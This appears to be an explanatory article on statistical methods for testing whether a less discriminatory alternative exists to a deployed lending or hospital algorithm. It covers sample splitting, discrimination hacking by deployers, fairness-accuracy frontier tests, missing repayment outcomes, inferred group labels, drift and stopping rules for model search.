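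Step 6 halves the significance level from 5% to 2.5% because the splits reuse the same people, so their p-values are related in ways that are hard to calculate. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of a p-value below 2.5%. Averaged over many imaginary datasets, at most 2.5% of splits have p-values that low. The test rejects the null hypothesis only when at least half of a dataset's splits have p-values below 2.5%. If that happened for more than 5% of datasets, those datasets alone would bring the average above 2.5%. The test therefore wrongly rejects the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, however closely the splits are related.

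The same reasoning works for p-values other than the median. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) gives the general rule, which is to multiply the q-th smallest of U p-values by U/q. For the median, the multiplier is two, which is equivalent to halving the threshold. For the smallest p-value, it is U, the ordinary Bonferroni correction. *On the universal calibration of heavy-tailed combination tests* (2025) advises against relying on the smallest p-value when combining repeated splits.

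### Why one split is not enough

A single split is enough for a valid test if the analyst runs it once and reports the result. But an analyst who wants to reject the null hypothesis can change the random seed and run it again. If each new split had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one. The court would see one split with a p-value below 5% and could not tell from the report that the analyst had tried others.

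The choice of split can change the result substantially, even when nobody chooses it to favour a particular outcome. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, reanalysed data on 390 candidates in an experiment with party primaries in Sierra Leone. The method they examined repeatedly splits the data to select which of 48 characteristics are useful for predicting a candidate's support among party officials. The number selected varied with the random split. The two most common results were 14 characteristics and none, and each occurred more than a fifth of the time.

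Auerbach and colleagues model the problem as a game between a policymaker, who sets the rules of the test, and an analyst, who carries it out and may rerun it. They find that seven independent splits are enough to protect a test at the 5% level. Seven can be enough because the median of seven p-values falls below 2.5% only if at least four of them do. If each has a 2.5% chance of doing so, the probability is about 35 × 0.025⁴, or roughly 1 in 78,000 after small adjustments. An analyst would have to repeat the full set of seven splits tens of thousands of times to expect one success.

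But splits of the same dataset are not independent in this sense. Suppose that by bad luck the lender's 4,000 applicants make a useless candidate look good, so that 30% of all possible splits give a p-value below the threshold. An analyst using one split would need three or four tries on average to get a p-value that passes. With seven splits, the median p-value would pass about 13% of the time, so eight tries would usually be enough. With 101 splits, the chance falls to about 1 in 75,000. Seven splits is therefore better treated as a minimum, and a court with a fast computer has little reason not to use more.

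Ritzwoller and Romano propose a way to choose the number of splits. The analyst sets a tolerance, such as a tenth of a percentage point, and keeps adding splits until the result of a second run on the same data would be unlikely to differ by more than that. The opposing expert can then repeat the analysis with new seeds and expect nearly the same result. A court could also choose the seed, which would stop the analyst from picking a favorable split, though the court's seed might still produce an unlucky one.

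The median rule usually rejects less often than it could because it allows for the worst possible relationship between splits. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, averages the estimates instead of combining p-values. In the simplest version, the analyst trains one model on each half, tests it on the other half and averages the two results, so everyone in the sample serves as a test case. In Fava's simulations, repeating this over many splits detected real effects more often than existing methods did. But Fava shows that the usual confidence interval can be too narrow when comparing two models, as an LDA test does, so an expert who averaged the results and applied the textbook formula could overstate the evidence. He derives a different interval for that case.

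With any method that uses several splits, a rejection is evidence that a better model exists, but it doesn't identify one that the lender could adopt. Each split produces its own candidate, so 101 splits may produce 101 different models. This is a legal drawback because Title VII requires a particular alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. A plaintiff could run the winning search method once more on all the data and offer the result, but would then have no unused applicants to test it on. Setting aside a final sample at the start would solve this, but it would weaken the search.

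### The hospital algorithm

The commercial hospital algorithm that Auerbach and colleagues tested is a well-known case of algorithmic bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied about 43,500 white and 6,100 Black patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients with the top 3% of risk scores, roughly 1,500 people, for its extra-care programme. At that cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted medical costs, and the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

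The 2019 study had already suggested that predicting illness directly would reduce the racial disparity. The newer test checks whether the data contain enough evidence to conclude that some algorithm would reduce it without making the programme worse at finding sick people of either race.

When accuracy was measured by chronic illness, the test rejected the null hypothesis for reductions in the disparity of up to the 64% mentioned earlier. Rejecting it at the 5% level requires a median p-value below 2.5% for each size of reduction.

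An analyst can test many sizes of reduction without a further correction, as long as the splits and candidates stay the same throughout. The claims are nested, so any candidate that passes at 64% also passes at 30%, and testing a larger reduction creates no extra chances of a false positive. One can read the 64% as a cautious lower estimate of the reduction that was possible.

The hospital is an unusually favourable case. It had tens of thousands of patients, and the researchers could observe later illnesses among people whom the programme had not enrolled. A lender doesn't normally learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If the hospital needed to find the sickest patients, its algorithm was also predicting the wrong thing, so replacing it could bring large improvements. A lender whose model already predicts default reasonably well should expect smaller improvements and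 will need more data to prove them.

### When the test does not reject

With health costs as the measure of accuracy, the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Such a result has three possible explanations: no better algorithm exists, the sample was too small to confirm one, or the search failed to find it. The first is plausible here, because the developers had built the algorithm to predict costs, so it may have been hard to beat at that task. But the p-value alone can't distinguish between the three.

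In the invented lender's case, a small sample can easily make the test miss an LDA. Suppose the candidate from the previous section, which narrows the gap by four points, loses 0.3 points of accuracy in each group. If the law tolerates a loss of one point, this candidate is an LDA. Suppose also that the search finds it every time and the lender knows everyone's outcome. Testing on half the applicants means 1,000 people per group. The p-value for the gap will be below 2.5% about 96% of the time, but the one for accuracy will be that low only 17% of the time in group A and 13% in group B. All three will be that low on only about 2% of splits. If the test uses a single accuracy figure for all applicants, both p-values will be that low on about 24% of splits. Either way, the lender would probably "pass" even though its model has a valid alternative.

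Before running the test, an analyst can calculate its power to detect an improvement large enough to matter legally. If the power is 2%, a failure to reject is almost no evidence in the lender's favor. Confidence intervals for the candidate's accuracy and gap are more informative than the test result, because they show which improvements are consistent with the data.

A weak search is harder to detect. One clue is how the candidates performed on the first half of the data, which the search used to choose them. If none looked better than the deployed model on that half, the search method may be too crude, or no better model may exist. If they looked much better on the first half but did badly on the second, the search probably fitted chance patterns in the first half. The analyst can also create artificial data in which a better model is known to exist and check whether the search finds it.

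Simple models allow a stronger check. Gillis and colleagues' method can prove that no linear model would do better on the applicants used in the search, so a weak search can't be the reason no better linear model was found. For searches that retrain a model with different random seeds, Hays and colleagues offer a statistical rule for when to stop.

### Manipulated tests of disparity

Deployers can also use a lucky search result to present a model as fairer than it is. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) calls this discrimination hacking, after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant. A developer can do it unintentionally by picking the model with the smallest gap on one test sample.

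Their experiment used mortgage records from Boston and four common types of model, all trained to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women. They split the records into training and test data in ten random ways. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, had by far the largest gap on average. But on one of the ten splits it had the smallest:

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits | Gap on the split that favoured logistic regression |
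|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Decision tree | 10.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Random forest | 9.5 points | 10.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 points | 8.4 points |

A lender that preferred logistic regression could report only the split in the last column. Logistic regression's accuracy on that split was 92.6%, similar to the other models', so the report would not look odd.

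The same thing happened on a German credit dataset, where logistic regression had the largest average gap, 9.2 points, but a gap of only 0.8 points on its best split. That result is weaker evidence about the models because the dataset has only 1,000 records, about 70% of them for men. If a fifth of the records serve as the test sample, the gap has a standard error of about seven points. A model with no true gap would show one of five or six points on average, in one direction or the other. With so little data, a ranking of the four models by fairness is close to random.

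Repeated splitting protects against a lucky test sample but not against a change in the applicants. In another experiment, Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested models on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and applied them to a more rural area nearby. The random forest had the smallest gap in Suffolk County, at 1.0 point, but its gap was 5.9 points in the rural area. The support vector machine's gap rose from 1.1 to 2.7 points, which was the smallest of the four models in the rural area. Randomly splitting the Suffolk County records could not have revealed this, because both halves come from the same county. A lender expanding into a new region therefore needs test data from that region.

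Deployers can also choose what to measure, and *Fairness Hacking* (2023) distinguishes two ways of doing so. One is to keep the same measure of fairness but add or drop protected characteristics until the result looks good, for example by reporting gaps by sex but not by race. The other is to try different measures and leave out the unfavourable ones. The invented lender's first candidate model narrowed the selection-rate gap but widened the gap in refusals among good borrowers, so the lender could make it look better or worse than the deployed model by reporting only one of the two gaps. Correcting for the number of comparisons can deal with testing many characteristics, but it doesn't help much with a choice between measures, because they capture different things and a deployer can usually give a respectable reason for the one it prefers.

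US lenders have had considerable freedom to make such choices. Participants interviewed by Black, Bogen and colleagues attributed the variety in their firms' disparity tests partly to regulators' lack of clear expectations. One engineer said that as long as a test was reasonable, there was no "black and white, right or wrong, answer". Where regulators had been specific about methods, firms' practices had become more alike.

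Black, Gillis and Hall point out that courts have long made plaintiffs show that a disparity is not due to chance in the sample, and argue that firms claiming their models are fair should face similar scrutiny. They recommend that firms report confidence intervals for fairness as they do for accuracy, register their tests in advance and keep a record of every analysis. The record would provide the accurate count of tests that the Bonferroni correction requires. But it is the recommendation firms are most likely to resist, because it would also give a plaintiff a list of every fairer model the firm had rejected.

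They also suggest that regulators test models on a hypothetical set of applicants that developers have not seen, which would make it harder to tune a model to the test. This protection weakens if developers can submit many models and see the results, because each result reveals a little about the hidden applicants. Regulators would therefore have to replace the set regularly.

Plaintiffs can also hack, by using data from after deployment to choose among models that looked identical during development. Laufer and colleagues note that a model chosen this way is still more likely than not to have the smaller disparity in the future. That might satisfy the ordinary civil standard of proof, but it is weak evidence of the size of the improvement, which the search will have exaggerated.

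## Testing against every possible model, and with missing data

A test that searches for a better model can miss one because the search was poor. To avoid this, the analyst can estimate the best results that any rule could achieve with the lender's inputs, without picking a candidate model, and test whether the deployed model's results are among them.

### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) define three terms in *Algorithm Design*. A group error is the average loss from the decisions about one group, such as the share of its applicants whom a model wrongly approves or refuses. The feasible set contains every pair of group errors that some rule could produce from the available inputs. The fairness-accuracy frontier contains the feasible pairs for which no other feasible pair has lower errors for both groups and a smaller difference between them.

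Suppose the invented lender's inputs sort its 4,000 applicants into only four types, and it knows who would repay:

| Type | Group A: would repay / default | Group B: would repay / default | Deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 / 60 | 855 / 45 | Approves |
| 2 | 160 / 40 | 200 / 100 | Refuses |
| 3 | 110 / 90 | 60 / 140 | Refuses |
| 4 | 90 / 310 | 85 / 515 | Refuses |

The deployed model misclassifies 21.0% of group A and 19.5% of group B. Approving type 2 as well would lower the error rates to 15.0% and 14.5%, and the gap between them from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5, so the deployed model is not on the frontier. Approving type 3 too would give error rates of 14.0% and 18.5%, which is better for group A and worse for group B. The frontier runs between these two results, through the points reached by approving a random fraction of type 3. Approving a tenth of type 3 would make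 both error rates 14.9%.

Liang and colleagues call inputs group-balanced if the most accurate rule for each group gives that group a lower error than the other group, as here. Moving along the frontier then lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Otherwise the inputs are group-skewed, which can happen when a lender has more accurate records for one group. The frontier then has an extra stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the difference between them shrinks. Someone who cares strongly about equality might accept a model from that stretch, but a court would be unlikely to consider it an LDA, because it would serve the business need less well.

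This version of the frontier measures fairness by the difference in error rates, but courts mostly look at selection rates. Liu and colleagues allow fairness to be measured separately from error, so each rule has three figures: an error for group A, an error for group B and a selection-rate gap. The rule that approves types 1 and 2 also beats the deployed model in this three-figure version. Its selection rates are 70% and 60%, a gap of 10 points compared with the deployed model's 15.

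This analysis treats an unpaid loan and a refused good borrower as equally bad. Type 2 applicants repay 72% of the time, which is below the 75% cutoff for a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If each unpaid loan counts as three errors, the deployed model is on the frontier, because no other rule does as well for group B. As with the hospital algorithm, the answer depends on how the deployer defines its business need.

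### The support function

With four types, one can check every rule by hand. Real inputs such as income and debt produce too many combinations for that. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) avoids checking each rule by describing the feasible set through its support function.

A lender could use one rule for half its applicants and another for the rest, chosen at random, and its results would then fall midway between those of the two rules. The feasible set therefore has no holes or dents, which makes it convex. A convex set is completely determined by how far it extends in each direction, and the support function measures that distance. With three figures for each rule, it is

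h(q) = the maximum over all rules of q₁e_A + q₂e_B + q₃d,

where e_A and e_B are the group errors, d is the selection-rate gap and the three numbers in q set the direction. They work like weights. Since low errors are better, the useful quantity is −h(−q), the lowest weighted total that any rule can reach. If the two errors have weights of one half each and the gap has no weight, the lowest total in the example is 14.75%, from approving types 1 and 2. The deployed model's total is 20.25%.

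The calculation does not require a search through whole rules, because the best decision for one type does not depend on the decision for another. For each combination of inputs X, let θ₁(X) be the contribution to the three figures if the lender approves and θ₀(X) the contribution if it refuses. Then

h(q) = the average over applicants of max{q·θ₀(X), q·θ₁(X)}.

In the example, approving type 3 removes 20 errors in group A and adds 80 in group B. If the gap has no weight, the best rule approves type 3 only when an error in group A counts more than four times as much as one in group B.

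### Testing whether the deployed model is on the frontier

Liu and Molinari compare the feasible set with a second set, C, which contains every result at least as good as the deployed model's on all the measures, whether or not any rule can achieve it. If the deployed model is on the frontier, the two sets touch only at its own result, and a flat surface can pass between them. If it is not, they overlap and no such surface exists. The null hypothesis, that no LDA exists, becomes

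the minimum over q of [h_C(q) + h(−q)] = 0,

where h_C is the support function of C and neither group's error may have a negative weight. The expression in brackets is the amount by which the best rule beats the deployed model under a given set of weights. A minimum of zero means that, under some weights, nothing beats the deployed model. In the four-type example the minimum is well above zero. When the weights on the two errors add up to one, the best rule is always at least five points better.

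With real data, the analyst has to estimate, for each combination of inputs, how likely people are to repay and to belong to each group. In their 2025 revision, Liu and Molinari use debiased machine learning, which generally involves training prediction models on one part of the data, applying them to another part, and adding a correction so that small prediction errors have little effect on the final estimate. Applied to algorithms for managing hospital care, the method produced alternatives that were both fairer and more accurate.

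Liu, Molinari and the economist Amilcar Velez describe the newest form of the test in a draft from October 2026. It addresses a problem that arises when the deployed model is on the frontier, and so is itself the best rule for some set of weights. The estimates of its performance and of the best possible performance then come from the same decisions about the same people, so their sampling errors cancel and the usual method of setting a critical value does not work. The new test in effect tosses a coin for each person. If it lands heads, the person counts one and a half times towards the deployed model's figures and half a time towards the frontier, and if it lands tails, the reverse. The errors then no longer cancel, and in large samples the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time.

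The tradeoff is a lower chance of detecting some real improvements. An analyst could also rerun the coin tosses until the result looks good, as with a random split of the data, so a court would again have reason to choose the random seed.

### Rules a lender could not use

The frontier test counts every rule that uses the given inputs, including many that no lender could adopt. A rule might be too irregular for the lender to explain a refusal, for example, and credit law requires lenders to give reasons. The sample-splitting test can exclude such rules in advance. Rejecting the null hypothesis in the frontier test shows that a better rule exists, but the plaintiff still has to show that there is one the lender could use.

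These rules also carry a legal risk. None of them takes group membership as an input, but a rule chosen to narrow the gap will favour types of applicant that are common in group B. If the inputs include an address, the best rule may in effect use the neighbourhood as a proxy for race.

The test's breadth is more useful to a deployer trying to show that no alternative exists, because if no rule of any kind could improve on the deployer's model, no usable rule could either. But failing to reject the null hypothesis proves little if the sample is small.

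The test could also miss an alternative for much the same reason that a crude search would. If the prediction models are poor, the analyst will misjudge which types to approve and underestimate what the best rule could achieve. However, the opposing expert can at least check how well the models predict repayment.

### Repayment the lender never sees

In practice, a lender learns whether people repay only if they received a loan, but the analysis so far has assumed that it knows whether everyone would repay. This selective labels problem affects the sample-splitting test as much as the frontier test. If a candidate model approves people who were denied loans, the lender cannot fully check the model against its records.

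The candidate that approves 59% of group A and 48% of group B refuses 100 people whom the deployed model approved. The lender knows that 85 of them repaid and 15 defaulted. The candidate also approves 140 people whom the deployed model refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Both models refuse another 1,760 people, whose outcomes are also unknown.

On the 100 known cases, the candidate makes 70 fewer correct decisions than the deployed model. The rest depends on the 140:

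| How many of the 140 would repay | Change in correct decisions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (worst case) | −210 | −5.25 points |
| 85 | −40 | −1.0 point |
| 99 | −12 | −0.3 points |
| 105 | 0 | None |
| All (best case) | +70 | +1.75 points |

The earlier comparison, which showed a loss of 0.3 points, assumed that 99 would repay. Without that assumption, the data are consistent with anything from a large loss to a moderate gain. The table shows that, with a margin of one point and ignoring sampling error, the candidate is acceptable if at least 85 of the 140, or 61%, would repay. This narrows the dispute to whether that rate is plausible, given that 85% of the 100 borrowers repaid. If the deployed model predicts repayment better than chance, the people it refused should repay somewhat less often than those it approved.

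An analyst must use the same assumption about the missing people for both models. If the analyst calculates each model's range separately, the deployed model's accuracy could be anywhere from 49.9% to 97.4% and the candidate's from 48.1% to 95.6%, so it seems impossible to tell which is more accurate. But most of the width of those ranges comes from the 1,760 people whom both models refuse, and these people don't affect which model is more accurate.

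Splitting the figures by group can show more. Suppose that 60 of the 100 known cases are from group A, and 51 of those 60 people repaid. The candidate makes 42 fewer correct decisions about these 60 than the deployed model does, and it approves only 40 new people from group A. Even if all 40 repaid, the candidate would still make two fewer correct decisions overall in group A. It therefore cannot match the deployed model's accuracy in group A on this sample, whatever the missing outcomes are.

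### An alternative that is better in every case

Liu and colleagues ask whether any rule beats the deployed model under every possible pattern of missing outcomes. They show that checking one of the infinitely many patterns is enough. In that pattern, each person whose outcome is missing would have defaulted if the deployed model refused them and repaid if it approved them.

This is the worst pattern for every challenger at once. A missing outcome affects the comparison only when the challenger and the deployed model disagree about that person, and in those cases this pattern always makes the deployed model right. A challenger that still wins must therefore win by at least as much under every other pattern.

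If the deployed model is off the frontier under this pattern, their method constructs one alternative that is more accurate for both groups under every pattern, with a selection-rate gap no larger than before. It chooses the rule with the largest guaranteed accuracy gain for whichever group gains less. To be an LDA, the alternative must have a smaller gap, which the lender could get by giving up a little of the guaranteed accuracy. For example, approving a random 1% of the people the new rule refuses would shrink the gap by 1%.

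If the deployed model is on the frontier under this pattern, the data are consistent with there being no LDA, but they do not show that none exists.

The result depends on how many outcomes are missing. Suppose the lender's records date from a time when loan officers made the decisions, and the question is whether its new model should approve type 2, which has 200 applicants from group A and 300 from group B:

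| | Officers approved 90% of type 2 | Officers approved 40% of type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid / defaulted, group A | 144 / 36 | 64 / 16 |
| Repaid / defaulted, group B | 180 / 90 | 80 / 40 |
| Outcome unknown, both groups | 50 | 300 |
| Change in accuracy for group A | +4.4 to +6.4 points | −3.6 to +8.4 points |
| Change in accuracy for group B | +3.0 to +6.0 points | −7.0 to +11.0 points |
| Change in selection-rate gap | −5 points | −5 points |

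In the first case, approving type 2 is better no matter how many of the missing people would have repaid. In the second, the borrowers repaid at the same rates, but too many outcomes are unknown. A gain is guaranteed only if borrowers known to have repaid make up more than half of the type in each group.

This is a demanding standard, and some lenders cannot use the method. Liu and colleagues assume that for every combination of inputs, the records contain some people who repaid and some who did not. A lender whose software refuses everyone below a cutoff has no repayment records for those people. In the worst case, they would all default, so no challenger could gain by approving any of them. A plaintiff could win only by finding types of applicant that the lender approves even though most of them default, and few lenders make that mistake. If courts required proof without assumptions, lenders'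 refusals would therefore protect them from such challenges.

The method also measures accuracy only by the share of wrong decisions and fairness only by the selection-rate gap, so it doesn't yet cover a lender that counts a default as three errors. Nor does it yet allow for sampling error, though Liu and colleagues are still developing a statistical test that would.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

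A more precise answer requires an assumption about why outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues obtain a single estimate, rather than a range, by assuming that selection depends only on recorded data. Among applicants with the same recorded data, those who got loans must be as likely to repay as those who did not. Every applicant must also have had some chance of approval and some chance of refusal.

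The analyst can then weight each borrower by one divided by the probability of approval, so that borrowers also represent similar people who were refused. If officers approved 40% of type 2, each of those borrowers counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. In group A, the 64 people who repaid become 160, and the 16 who defaulted become 40. In group B, the 80 who repaid become 200, and the 40 who defaulted become 100. Approving type 2 would therefore improve accuracy by an estimated 6.0 points in group A and 5.0 in group B. The method without assumptions gave a range that included large drops in accuracy. The weighting approach works with any measure of loss, so the lender can count defaults more heavily, and it has a version of the frontier test.

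The assumption fails if the decision-makers knew something that is not in the records. Liu and colleagues mention interviews, documents, free text and unrecorded history. Suppose the officers met the type 2 applicants and refused those who seemed unreliable, and their judgment was good enough that only 40% of the people they refused would have repaid. The true gains would then be 1.2 points in group A and 0.2 in group B, so the estimate would have been far too optimistic. An analyst cannot detect this from the data alone, because checking would require the missing outcomes.

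Collecting more inputs makes the assumption more believable but the second condition harder to meet. With more inputs, there are more combinations of values for which the lender approved almost nobody. If it approved 1% of applicants with some combination, each borrower stands in for 100 applicants, and a single default can change the result.

The assumption is safest when a fully automated model made the decisions from recorded inputs, since no officer added private impressions. But such a model usually refuses everyone below its cutoff, which violates the second condition. A lender can satisfy both by approving some of those applicants at random. If it lent to 50 of the 500 type 2 applicants, it could expect about 14 of the loans to go unpaid, in addition to the 105 it already has. The estimated gain for group B would still be rough, because it would rest on about 30 people, and its 95%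 interval would run from roughly zero to ten points. A larger trial would be more precise but cost more, and a court might reasonably ask who should pay for it.

### When the lender has to infer group membership

All the methods so far assume that the lender knows which group each applicant belongs to, but many lenders infer it from surname and address. Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, so the odds that the applicant does are 2 to 3. If members of group B are three times as likely as members of group A to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds become 2 to 1, and the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 67%. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is often not quite true.

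If the lender assigns each applicant to the likelier group, some will be put in the wrong one. Suppose this happens to a random 20% of each group. The 2,000 people labelled A then include 1,600 from group A and 400 from group B, and 57% of them get a loan. Among those labelled B, 48% do. The measured gap is 9 points, although the true gap is 15. The measured gap shrinks further when one group is small. With 3,600 people in group A and 400 in group B, most of those labelled B would belong to group A, and the measured gap would be only about 4 points.

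Labeling mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people in group B live in areas where most residents belong to group A, so the lender labels them A. These 500 tend to have higher incomes, and 60% of them get loans, against 40% of the other 1,500. If the lender labels everyone in group A correctly, the measured rates are 60% for group A and 40% for group B. The measured gap is 20 points, but the true gap is still 15.

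Analysts can avoid sorting people by a cutoff if they use the probabilities themselves, so that someone with a 67% chance of being in group B counts as two-thirds of a person in that group. But the resulting gap is still wrong if members of one group get loans more often than members of the other who have the same surname and address. If group A is the one that does better, the method understates the disparity.

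An LDA test depends on how these errors affect the comparison between two models. If the mislabelling is unrelated to either model's decisions, it shrinks both gaps in the same proportion. With 20% random errors, the candidate's reduction from 15 points to 11 would appear as one from 9 to 6.6. The proportional reduction is still 27%, but the absolute reduction falls from 4 points to 2.4, so a plaintiff who had to prove a reduction of 3 points would fail. Detecting the smaller difference would also take nearly three times as many applicants.

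A search that uses the inferred groups can have the opposite problem and overstate how much a model narrows the gap. Suppose it finds a model that approves 100 more of the 2,000 people labelled B, but 20 of those 100 actually belong to group A. The measured gap shrinks by 5 points. The true selection rate rises by 4 points in group B and 1 point in group A, so the true gap shrinks by only 3. The model partly favours people whose names and addresses look like group B's. Testing it on new applicants would not reveal this if the lender inferred their groups in the same way.

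The best way to check inferred group labels is to compare them with the answers of people who have stated their own group. Mortgage lenders usually have such records. Error rates may be different for personal loans, so a lender that uses rates from mortgage data should test how much its conclusion changes if they are somewhat higher or lower. If the size of the error is known, the lender should correct its estimate of the gap rather than stop measuring it, despite the FTC's objections to these methods.

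### Drift

The people in a test sample applied in the past, but a new model will be used on people who apply later. Drift is any change between the two groups that affects a model's results. A confidence interval does not account for drift, and adding more records from the same period does not correct this.

The mix of applicants can change. In the four-type example, approving type 2 cuts the gap by 5 points because type 2 makes up 10% of group A and 15% of group B. If the lender advertises in a new region and type 2 grows to 14% of group A, the reduction falls to 1 point. A lender can spot this quickly by running both models on new applications, without waiting for anyone to repay. It can also adjust its old accuracy figures by giving more weight to past applicants of the types that have become more common. That works only if the old records include enough people of each type and each type's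 repayment rate has not changed.

Repayment rates can change too, which is harder to detect because the lender might not find out until the loans come due. When 72% of type 2 would repay, approving them improves accuracy by 5.5 points, but if a recession lowered the figure to 45%, approving them would reduce accuracy by 1.25 points. Comparing the two models on the same people cancels the effect of changes that affect both equally, such as a rise in defaults among people both approve, but not the effect of changes among people the models disagree about, who may be closest to the cutoff and most exposed to a downturn.

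A random split cannot detect drift, so the analyst should train the models on older applications and test them on the most recent ones with known outcomes. Reporting results by period also helps. Suppose the candidate that narrowed the gap by 4 points over a year did so by 6, 5, 3 and 2 points in successive quarters. The average does not show this possible decline. But each quarter has only about 1,000 applicants, so the fall from 6 to 2 has a standard error of about 2.2 points and could still be chance. Another quarter or two of applications would help show whether the decline is real, and this check needs no repayment data.

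## How much searching is enough

Critics of a duty to search object that the search has no natural end, since a lender can keep retraining its model with new random seeds. Hays and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. They treat retraining as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone pays for each new model and has to decide when to stop and keep the best one so far.

The lender estimates the cost of training and checking one more model and the dollar value of cutting the selection-rate gap by one point. It should keep searching as long as the cut it expects from the next model, in points, exceeds that cost divided by the value of a point. If a model costs $500 and a point is worth $1,000, the lender should continue while it expects the next model to cut the gap by more than half a point.

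Every model in the search has to meet the lender's business need. The lender can ensure this by setting a minimum accuracy and discarding any model that falls short, but it still pays for the discarded models. If only one in five is accurate enough, the lender pays for five models, on average, to get one it can use.

### The chance and size of an improvement

The expected gain from the next model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average size of the improvement if it does. Suppose the smallest gap the hypothetical lender has found is 10 points. A gap can't fall below zero, so the next model can improve on it by at most 10 points.

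The chance that the next model beats the best so far depends on where that best model would rank among all the models the training procedure could produce, ordered from the smallest gap to the largest. If it ranks exactly at the 3% mark, the next model has a 3% chance of beating it. The lender doesn't know this rank, but the more models it has trained, the less likely it is that the best of them ranks badly. The probability that *t* models all miss the top share *p* is (1 − p)ᵗ. With 59 models and p = 5%, that probability is just under 5%. The lender could therefore say with 95% confidence that a 60th model has at most a 5% chance of beating the best so far, so its expected gain is at most 5% of 10 points, or half a point.

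This calculation works only if the lender decides in advance to train 59 models. If it checks after every model and stops as soon as the figure looks good, it gives itself many chances to be wrong. Hays and colleagues use a formula that allows for this:

pₜ = 1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), for t of 2 or more,

where α is the accepted risk of error, here 5%. With 95% probability, the true chance of a better model stays at or below pₜ for every *t* at once. Such a bound is called anytime-valid, because it holds however often one looks and whenever one stops.

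The proof resembles a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets before each new model that it will miss the top share θ. At fair odds, each win multiplies the money by 1/(1 − θ), and one loss wipes it out. The gambler doesn't know which θ to choose, so they spread the dollar evenly over all values from 0 to 1. If the best model after *t* rounds ranks at V, only the bets on values of θ below V have survived, and together they are worth

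∫₀ⱽ (1 − θ)⁻ᵗ dθ = [(1 − V)^(−(t − 1)) − 1] / (t − 1).

In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into more than $20 is at most 1 in 20. So with at least 95% probability, this total never exceeds 20, which is 1/α. Setting the total equal to 1/α and solving for V gives the formula.

If the best gap stays at 10 points, the bounds are:

| Models trained | Most likely the next one is to be better | Largest expected gain from the next one |
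|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 points |
| 61 | 11% | 1.1 points |
| 158 | Just under 5% | Just under 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 points |

A lender with a threshold of half a point would stop after 158 models. That is 99 more than a search with a fixed length would need, because the lender is free to check the results after every model.

The lender can stop sooner if it assumes more. If better models are always at least as rare as slightly worse ones, the average improvement is at most half the current gap, and 70 models are enough. If no acceptable model could have a gap below 6 points, 54 are enough. But the lender would have to justify either assumption before the search, and it is hard to see how it could know the smallest possible gap. Hays and colleagues also tried estimating the size of the improvement from the models already trained. In their experiments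 this made the bounds slightly worse, because the 5% risk of error also had to cover the extra estimates.

### How quickly the gains ran out

Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether someone in Alabama had a job, and whether a mortgage application in New York led to a loan. The two groups were white people and everyone else. They used logistic regressions, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which build up a prediction from many small decision trees.

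To judge the rule, the researchers needed to know each model's true gap, so they treated each full dataset as the whole population. They drew 45 samples of 3,000 records each. For each sample, they trained 5,000 models on random parts of it and measured every model's gap on the full dataset. They could then simulate thousands of searches by drawing from the resulting pools of models.

The largest and smallest gaps were often about 20 percentage points apart, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five. The main exception was random forests on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the smallest gap might lower accuracy by about 5%. But the extremes of such large pools exaggerate how much retraining can reduce the gap. In eight of the nine combinations of dataset and model type, the standard deviation of the gaps was only one to two points. If gaps were normally distributed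 with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the smallest gap among 60 models would be about three points below the average.

In every combination, the true expected gain from training another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models. In several it was tiny after fewer than ten. The stopping rule can't use the true gain, which is unknown in practice, so following it typically meant training tens of models too many, and more than that for logistic regression and on the mortgage data. Most of the excess comes from allowing for the possibility that any better model has no gap at all.

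These numbers may not apply to a real lender. Hays and colleagues expect retraining to produce less variation with more data, and they note that credit models are often trained on hundreds of thousands or millions of records. Each model would also cost more to train.

### Limits of the certificate

A lender that stops by this rule gets a certificate it can show to a court, but the certificate covers only one training procedure. The procedure can choose at random among model types or settings, but the lender has to fix it in advance and can't adjust it in response to the results. So the engineer's firm described earlier, which used the results of each round to guide the next, wouldn't qualify.

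The basic bound depends only on the number of models and the best gap. A lender could therefore train 158 nearly identical models by only shuffling the order of the training records, and get the same certificate as a lender whose models varied widely. The certificate would be true, because more shuffling would achieve little, but dropping one input might achieve a lot. Hays and colleagues present their method as one part of a larger search and suggest that a firm should move on to other parts of model development once retraining stops producing worthwhile improvements. By contrast, the certificate that Gillis and colleagues can produce covers every linear model with the chosen inputs, however it is trained, but only for the applicants in the data.

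A more technical weakness is that the lender measures each gap on a sample. The guarantee holds only if the true improvement from a new best model is, on average, no larger than the measured one. This is plausible, because the model that looks best usually does so partly by chance. But the May 2026 version of the paper has the inequality in this assumption reversed, and the proof doesn't work that way. The paper's check of how often the assumption holds uses the same reversed inequality, so it provides little evidence for the assumption the proof needs.

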